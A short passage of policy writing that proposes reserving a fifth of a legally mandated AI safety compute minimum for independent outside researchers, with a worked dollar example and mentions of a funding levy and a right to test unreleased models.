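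A legislature could also combine the two instruments by reserving part of a compute minimum for outside researchers. Suppose each of five companies uses compute worth $10 billion a year, and the state sets a safety minimum of 10 percent. If an independent board assigned a fifth of that minimum to outside researchers, they would get compute worth $1 billion a year, and the companies' own teams would keep $4 billion. The companies could not relabel the outsiders' share as easily, because the people using it would have no stake in the companies' products. The outside researchers would still need salaries, which a small levy could cover, and a legal right to test unreleased models on the companies' machines.
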